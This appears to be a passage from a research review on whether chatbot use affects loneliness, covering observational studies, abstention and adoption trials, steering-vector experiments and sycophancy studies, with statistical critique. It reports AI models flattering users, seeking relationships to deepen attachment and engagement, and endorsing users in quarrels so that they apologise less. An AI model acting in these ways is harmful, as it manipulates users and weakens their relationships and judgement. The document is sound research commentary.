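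The trial helped test whether speaking aloud makes people more emotional, which the records could not show. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, but users had chosen which to use. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear sign that voice users showed more emotion, and the assistant gave more emotional cues in text than in either voice. They concluded that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice, a form of self-selection. However, nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and many were talking about topics they had not picked, so the trial might have missed an effect that depends on habit or free choice.

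### Two versions of the result

The main finding reported in March 2025 was that voice had mixed effects. After adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that users of either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users. This advantage shrank or reversed with long use, particularly for the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on topics of the user's choice. OpenAI wrote that voice was associated with better well-being "when used briefly, but worse outcomes with prolonged daily use".

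Fang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2025. In the new abstract, they report no significant effects of the experimental conditions, even though the conversations differed between conditions. They still report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

The earlier finding of a benefit from voice depended on adjusting for time, but the condition itself changed how long people talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while the two voice groups averaged 5.56 and 6.16, or 28% and 42% more. When a condition changes how long people talk, the adjustment is hard to trust, because text users and voice users who talked for the same number of minutes are no longer comparable.

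In an invented example of how badly this can go, half the participants are sociable and half are solitary. The solitary participants use both modes more, voice keeps everyone talking two minutes longer, and neither voice nor time spent talking affects loneliness.

| Participants | Daily minutes on text | Daily minutes on voice | Loneliness on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Solitary | 6 | 8 | 3 |

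Average loneliness is 2.5 in both groups, which correctly shows that voice does nothing. Now compare people who talked for six minutes. On text they are the solitary ones, with a loneliness of 3, and on voice they are the sociable ones, with a loneliness of 2. Voice seems to reduce loneliness by a whole point. A regression that adjusts for time would fit these numbers perfectly with

loneliness = 0.5 × minutes − 1 × voice,

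where voice is 1 for the voice group and 0 for the text group. The equation suggests that voice makes people less lonely and that each extra minute makes them lonelier, and both conclusions are false.

In the March results, as in the example, voice looked helpful and time looked harmful. That does not prove that the bias produced these results. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would solve the problem in the example, because it would distinguish the sociable people from the solitary ones. But questionnaires measure loneliness with error, and people who talk for longer may differ in ways no questionnaire covered, such as how much free time they have.

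Adjusting for usage time can also hide a real harm. Suppose an engaging voice makes people lonelier because they stay home talking to it when they would otherwise have gone out. The harm then comes from the extra minutes, so comparing people with equal minutes would miss it. It is safer to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they used the assistant. That comparison could still be biased if dropout differed between the groups, and with about 327 people in each mode, it could miss a small effect.

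The claim that voice helped "when used briefly" has the same weakness. Nobody assigned people to brief or prolonged use, so the two groups of voice users may already have differed from the start.

### People who chose to use it more

The link between heavier use and worse outcomes remained after the revision, and it is the finding most relevant to worries about heavy users. Participants had to complete at least 140 minutes of use over the month. Most aimed for roughly the minimum, and a few went far beyond it. The tenth of participants with the most total time socialized less at the end than at the start, and their dependence and problematic use had risen.

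Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, so this part of the trial is as observational as a survey. Phang and colleagues report three relevant correlations. People who socialized less at the start used the chatbot slightly more (r = −0.09), and people who used it more had a larger drop in socializing (r = −0.217). But people who socialized less at the start tended, if anything, to socialize more by the end (r = −0.069), probably in part because of regression to the mean.

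These figures make one explanation unlikely. If use and the change in socializing were related only because both depended on how sociable people were at the start, the correlation between them would be about

(−0.09) × (−0.069) ≈ 0.006,

which is close to zero and has the wrong sign. Differences in starting sociability, at least as the questionnaire measured them, therefore cannot account for the observed −0.217.

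Events during the month could still explain the correlation between heavier ChatGPT use and less socializing. If a participant's flatmate moves out in the second week, she may see fewer people and also talk to ChatGPT more. She would add to the correlation even if the chatbot had no effect on her or made the month easier. The correlation is also modest, with time spent using ChatGPT accounting for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socializing changed.

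The study randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, and the most common condition among the tenth who used the chatbot most was the engaging voice with no set topic. A large excess in that condition would suggest that a warm manner and a free choice of topic lead some people to use the chatbot much more. But this top tenth contained only about 98 people across all nine conditions, so a small excess could easily be due to chance.

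### What the trial could not compare

By the end of the month, participants were on average less lonely and socialized less than at the start. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how much of this would have happened without a chatbot.

The trial therefore supports neither the claim that ChatGPT made people lonelier nor the claim that it is harmless. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the study again, and later trials have included one. They also warn that 28 days may be too short for emotional well-being to change much.

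The trial also could not have shown much about training, because the engaging voice, like the models in the Google DeepMind experiments, followed instructions the researchers wrote.

### Companion apps and well-being

Self-selection is probably stronger on companion apps, because many people open them for company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Participants answered the survey once, and 237 of them also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2026.

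Estimates of how common companionship was varied widely with how the researchers measured it. Only 11.8% of participants chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their favourite chatbot in their own words. Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, so the last figure may reflect people's enjoyment of stories as much as their needs.

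More intense chatbot use overall went with higher well-being (a regression coefficient of 0.27). People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others with equally intense use (−0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). Companionship use also went with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions or from their chats.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap was wider among more intense users. A natural reading is that companionship users fare worse the more they use the app, but the coefficients do not show this. In the relevant model, each step up in intensity went with a rise of 0.30 in well-being for people with other main uses. For companionship users the figure was

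0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01,

or practically nothing. The gap widened because intense users of other kinds reported higher well-being, while companionship users reported about the same at every intensity. The widening was also absent when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions, and not statistically significant when they used the chats.

The results for self-disclosure are more worrying. Greater disclosure went with slightly higher well-being among people with other main uses (0.08), but with lower well-being among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). However, people in distress have more distress to disclose, which could explain the lower well-being. The donated chats fit that explanation, since conversations with high disclosure often dealt with emotional distress or suicidal thoughts.

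The survey contains direct signs of self-selection. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more to them. The size of this social network strongly predicted well-being, with a coefficient of about 0.5. In a model that included network size, the coefficient for companionship was −0.22, less than half the earlier figure, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. Network size may not explain the whole drop, because this model also left out intensity of use.

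Zhang and colleagues note that causation could run either way. People who rely on a chatbot for company may get into the habit of turning to it instead of other people, or people who already feel bad may seek its company and use it more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* leans towards a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to AI companions and then see even less of others. This is possible, but a survey that questions each person only once cannot detect it. The survey also recruited active users, so it missed anyone who had stopped after feeling better or worse.

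### Which came first

Asking the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness tends to come before chatbot use or after it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants were surveyed four times, four months apart, and 979 of the 2,149 completed all four surveys. Each time, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

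In its simplest form, this kind of analysis uses two equations. If L is loneliness, U is social use of chatbots, and t is the date of a survey, then

L(t + 1) = a × L(t) + b × U(t) + error

U(t + 1) = c × U(t) + d × L(t) + error.

A positive b means that people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. A positive d means that lonelier people later use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict, and both b and d can be positive.

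Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, isolation predicted more chatbot use later, and more use predicted more isolation later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier therefore depends on the measure. Folk and Dunn call the analyses exploratory and urge caution.

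Even if people become lonelier after they start using a chatbot, the chatbot may not be the cause. A man who is slowly losing touch with his friends might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel much lonelier by July, but he might have felt just as lonely without it. Folk and Dunn asked about some other likely causes, such as moving house or a breakup. People who had been through a major life event did not go on to use chatbots more, which is evidence against the idea that such events lead to both chatbot use and loneliness. But the list of events would miss a gradual change, such as worsening depression.

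The difference between the two measures might also come from noise. Suppose each person's true loneliness never changes, and chatbot use has a correlation of 0.2 with it but no effect on it. If the loneliness question has a reliability of 0.5, one answer measures true loneliness so poorly that chatbot use adds information about it, and b comes out at about 0.07 in standardized units. With a reliability of 0.9, b falls to 0.02. A single question could therefore suggest an effect where a more reliable scale would show almost none. Models that separate each person's usual level from passing changes avoid this error, but an event that makes someone both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots can still bias their estimates. The single question may instead have been the better measure, because a broad sense of connection to other people may take longer than a few months to decline.

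## Randomly assigning people to use or give up an assistant

The month-long ChatGPT trial had no group without a chatbot. Researchers can make that comparison in two ways. In an adoption trial, they ask randomly chosen people to start using an assistant, or to use it in a new way, while the others carry on as before or do something else. In an abstention trial, they ask a randomly chosen group of existing users to stop.

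If Y is a person's loneliness at the end of the study, an adoption trial of newcomers estimates

E[Y(start) − Y(never start)] among people who do not use an assistant,

and an abstention trial estimates

E[Y(continue) − Y(stop)] among people who do.

These averages can differ because they cover different people. Those who took up ChatGPT on their own may be the people who gain most from it, or whom it affects most. Giving up an assistant also differs from never having used one. A man who has used an assistant for two years may have lost the habit of asking his colleagues for help. Taking the assistant away for a fortnight shows how he copes without it now, which may differ from how he would have lived if he had never had it.

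### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, much as earlier researchers had paid people to give up Facebook. The 625 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had held an account for at least a month, and were willing to go without AI for $40 a week. The payment condition excluded anyone who would have wanted more money, perhaps including the people most attached to their assistant. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

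The researchers asked 306 participants to abstain for fourteen days and the other 319 to abstain for one day. They chose one day over none to reduce demand effects and uneven dropout. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome, which all participants used as their main browser. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes conversations on other devices. It could not detect use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants about lapses. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

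Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If it were 10 points on a given scale, the effect would be one point. The fourteen-day group also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). In daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people than the one-day group, and this gap widened over the two weeks. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working.

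When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. In 19% of answers, people said they had sought out more interaction, and in 8% they had turned to other people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Some got recipes from their families or brainstormed with colleagues. Another 9% of answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

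Two weeks after the abstention period ended, 442 participants answered a follow-up survey, and the gap in loneliness was 0.16. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.05 for the earlier estimate and 0.07 for the later one, so the apparent growth in the gap could easily be due to chance. The fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less than the others, but usage data from ChatGPT, which 326 participants shared, showed no significant difference.

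Participants knew how long they had agreed to abstain and reported their own loneliness and social contact, so those who went two weeks without AI, for a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71, may have been inclined to notice benefits. The researchers had registered a plan to compare scores at the start and end, but their main analysis used all five surveys. An analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size.

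Dropout is a further concern, because 26% of the one-day group failed to complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. If the extra people who left the one-day group were those whose loneliness was falling, their absence would make abstention look helpful. A rough calculation shows how different they would have to be. About 86% of the fourteen-day group finished and 74% of the one-day group, so the one-day group is missing about 12/86, or 14%, of the people who would have finished in the other group. To produce a false effect of 0.10, their loneliness would have had to fall by

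0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.7

standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain part of it.

### When people do not do as asked

About a fifth of the fourteen-day group lapsed, so the figure of 0.10 is the effect of asking people to abstain, which is probably smaller than the effect of abstaining. Suppose that 80% of people abstain when asked, that nobody in the comparison group does, and that the request makes no difference to those who ignore it. If abstaining lowers the loneliness of those who comply by c, the average fall across the whole group is

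0.8 × c + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10,

so c = 0.10 / 0.8 = 0.125. If some of the comparison group would abstain anyway, and nobody does the opposite of what they are asked, the divisor is the difference between the two groups' rates of abstention.

Leaving out the people who lapsed and comparing the rest with the comparison group undoes the randomization. Suppose abstaining has no effect, and the 20% who lapse are half a standard deviation lonelier than the 80% who comply. The compliers are then 0.1 standard deviations less lonely than the full group. Comparing them with the whole comparison group would show a benefit of 0.10, as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found, even though abstaining had no effect.

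For their trial, the calculation gives 0.10 / 0.81 ≈ 0.12, but its assumptions hold only roughly. A single detected message counted as a lapse. Someone who slipped on the thirteenth day had probably already felt most of the effect of abstaining, and counting that person as unaffected makes the estimate too high. Undetected use of other assistants would make it too low. The estimate also applies only to people who will stay away from AI for $40 a week. The effect on people who cannot stay away might be quite different, and the trial cannot measure it.

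### Assigning people to use a chatbot

Adoption trials have mostly used companion chatbots or personal conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and a researcher checked them. Both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

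Among the 155 people who finished, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, social health or the effect participants thought the task had on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to see it that way, and the same correlation appeared, more weakly, among people playing word games.

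Four weeks later, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued after the study, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Most people assigned to Replika evidently would not have chosen to keep using it. The trial therefore shows little about Replika's effect on people who seek out a companion app and use it for months.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to be a supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about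 2% in each of the other two groups.

The comparison with the journal estimates what the chatbot added to a minimal daily routine, and it found no detectable effect on loneliness. The comparison with the human partner estimates what a student would lose by texting Sam instead of a new acquaintance. The researchers stress in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that this second comparison does not show that Sam made anyone lonelier. The human partners also had an advantage. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) mentions that each pair met briefly in person before texting, and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end.

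*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most favourable results for chatbots. In one experiment, participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only rated their loneliness each day. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness was 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. But loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and no faster in the chatbot group. Each session seems to have brought some relief, but the relief didn't build up over the week. The journal version of the paper (2026) calls the reductions "momentary".

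In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. Compared with those who carried on as usual, these participants became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who had the conversations spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. According to the trial plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), participants kept their own record of compliance and the researchers did not see the conversations. The control group could keep using AI, so the trial estimates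 the effect of adding daily personal conversations to people's existing habits.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Assigned activity | Comparison | Length | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | Giving up AI assistants | Giving them up for one day | 14 days | Fell by 0.10 standard deviations |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | A daily personal conversation with AI | Carrying on as usual | 28 days | Rose |
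| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Chatting with Replika | Word games | 21 days | None detected |
| Li | 296 first-semester students | Texting a supportive chatbot | One-sentence journal | 14 days | None detected |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 adults who completed the week | Talking to a companion chatbot | Rating loneliness only | 7 days | Lower just after each session |

Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found an improvement within minutes of a conversation, whereas the other trials looked for changes over weeks. Both patterns can appear in the same people. The students in Li's study reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but two weeks of chats had no detectable effect on their loneliness.

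The choice of comparison activity can also turn a large estimated benefit into none. In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people spend one 15-minute session in different ways. Average loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to a chatbot, 7.1 among those who talked to another person and 3.1 among those who watched YouTube, and it rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing. The chatbot's estimated benefit is therefore 11.7 points compared with doing nothing, 3.7 compared with YouTube and about zero compared with human conversation. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

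The trials that detected no effect were also too small to rule out the effects found elsewhere. With about 77 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations in final scores. Li, with about 100 in each group, could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4. Adjusting for starting loneliness would lower both thresholds, but probably not as far as 0.10. Fréget and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.06. A small rise in loneliness is consistent with all these results.

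The length of the trials explains less. Guingrich and Graziano's participants used Replika for 21 days without a detectable effect on loneliness, while Zhao and colleagues found one after 14 days of abstention. How long people had used an assistant before the study may matter more. In the abstention trial, loneliness fell further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while how long they spent on it each day made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. But early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since people chose when to open an account.

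The participants also differed in how easily they could find other company. First-year students live among thousands of potential friends, and most of Li's participants were not very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that a companion chatbot could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That drop could be regression to the mean, so a randomized trial with isolated older adults is needed.

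The results do not divide neatly by type of use either. Participants in the French trial talked to AI about their feelings and concerns, while those in the abstention trial had mostly used it for practical tasks, but in both trials the group using more AI ended up lonelier, perhaps for different reasons. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that personal conversations with an AI might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. If so, some of the harm could come from dwelling on one's problems every day, with or without a chatbot. A comparison group that wrote about its feelings for as long as the others talked to AI would help to separate the effect of dwelling on problems from the effect of the chatbot. Li's journal group comes closest, but its members wrote only one sentence a day.

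### What takes the assistant's place

Rumination probably does not explain the abstention trial's results, because participants had seldom discussed personal matters with ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical help from AI displaces contact with other people. For example, a man might ask an assistant how to cook lentils instead of phoning his sister, and after many such missed conversations he may become lonelier.

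In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked for this pathway. Using a separate model for each factor, they estimated that greater satisfaction with social life after one week accounted for 0.054 standard deviations of the later fall in loneliness, and more time spent socializing for 0.025. Only abstaining was randomly assigned, not satisfaction or socializing. People who were already becoming less lonely may have enjoyed company more and sought more of it, which would produce the same pattern.

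The benefit of giving up an assistant also depends on who else is available to talk to. If the man's sister never answers the phone, he may turn to a search engine and be no less lonely. If she has given up AI too, she may start phoning him, and his loneliness would fall partly because she gave it up. A trial that recruits strangers from across a country will miss most of that effect.

The man may be lonelier only because getting recipes from the assistant replaced the phone call. A blunt assistant not trained on user ratings, or a good recipe website, could have had the same effect. Or the assistant may have kept him chatting with flattery that training had rewarded. Giving up the assistant removes both the recipes and the flattery, so a fall in his loneliness would not show whether the influence was incidental or learned. Adoption trials have the same limitation, because they assign people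 a whole assistant rather than one feature of its behaviour.

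## Randomly assigning how the assistant behaves

To learn whether the flattery or the missed phone calls made the man lonelier, researchers can give everyone an assistant and let chance decide only how it behaves. Suppose half the participants talk to a warm version for ten minutes a day and the other half talk to a curt one. Both versions give the same recipes and take the same amount of time away from other people. If the warm group ends up lonelier by more than luck would explain, the assistant's manner is responsible. The trial estimates

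E[Y(warm) − Y(curt)] with the same amount of use.

If researchers fix how much people use the assistant, they miss any harm that comes from longer conversations. To include that harm, they have to let people talk for as long as they like, as the month-long ChatGPT trial did once participants had met a daily minimum.

It is also hard to change one trait without changing others. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had people read conversations and rate the chatbot, and found that perceived sycophancy had three related parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three, and chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. A trial that relies on such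 an instruction therefore estimates the effect of changing these traits together.

### Instructions, fine-tuning and steering vectors

The easiest way to change an assistant's behaviour is to write instructions into the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. This works on commercial models whose inner workings outsiders can't access. But a user may be able to get the model to ignore its instructions, and a phrase like "fairly warm" doesn't set a precise level of warmth.

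Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. It is closest to what companies do when they build an assistant, but each strength of a trait needs a separate training run, and other traits may change too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which training models to be warm also made them more sycophantic.

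Kirk and colleagues used a third method. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction in the space of those numbers. If h stands for the activations at a chosen layer and v for the vector, the model carries on from

h + λv

instead of from h. The multiplier λ sets the strength. Positive values strengthen the trait, negative values produce its opposite, and zero leaves the model as it was.

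The trait they chose was relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion and self-disclosure. To find v, they collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. For a reply r, let g(r) be the amount by which adding dv to the activations raises the log-probability of r, where d is +1 or −1 at random. Training searches for the v that gives the highest average of

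log σ(βd × [g(seeking reply) − g(avoiding reply)]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. When d is +1, adding the vector has to favour the seeking reply. When d is −1, subtracting it has to favour the avoiding reply. The same vector therefore works in both directions.

Kirk and colleagues compared this method with prompting. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, scored by another model, increasing λ by one unit added 2.39 points. An equivalent step in written instructions added 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. They also simulated users who, halfway through a conversation, asked the model to change its manner. Prompted models' scores changed by about 4 points, while those of strongly steered models changed by less than 0.25. The unsteered model changed as readily as the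 prompted ones, so the researchers' main comparisons are between positive and negative values of λ, excluding zero.

Steering also changed more than one trait. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but some of the effects of relationship-seeking may still come from the model agreeing more with users.

### A month at five strengths

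Kirk and colleagues ran their main trial in spring 2025 with Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. They recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the trial. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a fixed λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British policy and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

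The researchers wanted to separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more even as they enjoy it less. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable and engaging the model was. The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

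At the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was about 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so about half of the change came from participants finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging over time. Participants rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

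Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking models scored 6.0 points higher on sadness at the end of the week and 10.3 points higher on feeling understood. Sadness rose in all groups by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer models. Scores for feeling understood fell, also faster with the warmer models.

The rise in sadness is weaker evidence of growing attachment than it looks, because most of it came in the final week. Until then, "finished this week" meant a break for the weekend, but in the final week it meant losing the model for good. The 6-point difference between the warm and cold groups does not have this problem, since both groups answered the same question on the same days.

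Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye weren't paid for the extra time. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). But warm models as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. The rate was highest at moderate warmth and rose again at the coldest setting, where 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse for it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity about how the model would respond.

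The trial found clearer effects on what people wanted and believed afterwards. Relationship-seeking models raised participants' stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.83 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46), adjusted for their pre-trial answers. They also raised participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious, with feelings and self-awareness, by 4.93 points, although most still doubted it. In the single-session trial, neither effect was detectable a month later.

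Using a warmer model for four weeks produced no detectable gain in psychosocial health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects of warmth over a month. The comparison does not show that using an AI is harmless, because both groups used one. Warmer models improved people's mood by 2.5 points just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

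Most of the effects were strongest at λ = 0.5, where people were most engaged, most attached, most inclined to see the model as a friend and most interested in future companionship. At λ = 1 they liked the model less and became less attached to it, perhaps because a program that claims a life of its own puts people off. But belief in AI consciousness kept rising with λ. Comparing only the two extremes would have missed the peak at 0.5. By the researchers' own grading, the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, not far below that.

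### One more person in 23

Averages can hide people who come to want the assistant more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues fitted two slopes for each participant, one for liking across the daily sessions and one for wanting across the four weeks, and sorted people by whether each slope was positive or negative.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
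| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call the pattern in the bottom left "decoupled dependency". It was more common with relationship-seeking models, and they express the difference as a number needed to harm:

1 / (share with the pattern on warm models − share on cold models) = 23.

For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. With the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people showed the pattern on warm models and 21% on cold ones. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which only looks for an increase, and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. When the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm model to people who discussed policy with a cold one, they found that for every 11 people, one more showed the pattern.

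"Dependency" is a strong name for this pattern. The sorting uses only the direction of each slope, so a person whose enjoyment falls by a point while their sadness rises by a point is grouped with someone in real distress. About 68% of participants counted as wanting the model more, and the final-week question probably explains part of that. Liking also started higher on the warm models, so it had further to fall, and someone could show the pattern and still enjoy their warm model more than most people enjoyed a cold one.

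The figure of one extra case in 23 also adds little to the averages. Liking fell over time on the warm models and rose on the cold ones. If everyone's slope shifted down by the same small amount, some people's liking would go from rising to falling, so the figure doesn't show that the warm models affected only a vulnerable minority.

### Where chance did not decide

Within each trial, the model's warmth, the topic and the use of memory were randomly assigned, but participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session trial. Although they came from the same pool, they signed up for different studies, and people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may differ from those who want a single session.

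This affects the most impressive-sounding result of the goodbye test. Roughly 44% of participants said goodbye after a month, compared with 28% after one session, so the odds were about twice as high. The month of conversations may have caused this, but so may the difference in who signed up or who stayed to the end.

People randomly assigned to discuss personal matters finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out which group had changed, Kirk and colleagues compared both with the single-session trial. The policy group seemed to have improved while the personal group stayed level, so they suggest that people who had personal conversations missed a benefit they could have had elsewhere. That interpretation depends on the comparison between trials.

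Participants who felt sadder at the end of each week also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship later. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may reflect a cycle in which attachment increases demand. But they randomly assigned the assistant's warmth, not participants' sadness, and people who already liked the idea of an AI companion might report both more sadness and more interest in seeking one.

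### Telling people they are right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied AI advice about quarrels. In two experiments, participants imagined being one of the people in a dispute, specifically the one whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In a third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

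| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The smaller effects in the live experiment are probably a better guide to ordinary use, because people know and care more about their own quarrels than about an imaginary one. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic replies and 50% after sycophantic ones.

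The first experiment also shows how to separate the effects of traits that occur together. It varied endorsement and friendliness independently, so some people read a warm reply that criticised them and others read a machine-like reply that took their side. Endorsement had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, while friendliness had no detectable effect on either.

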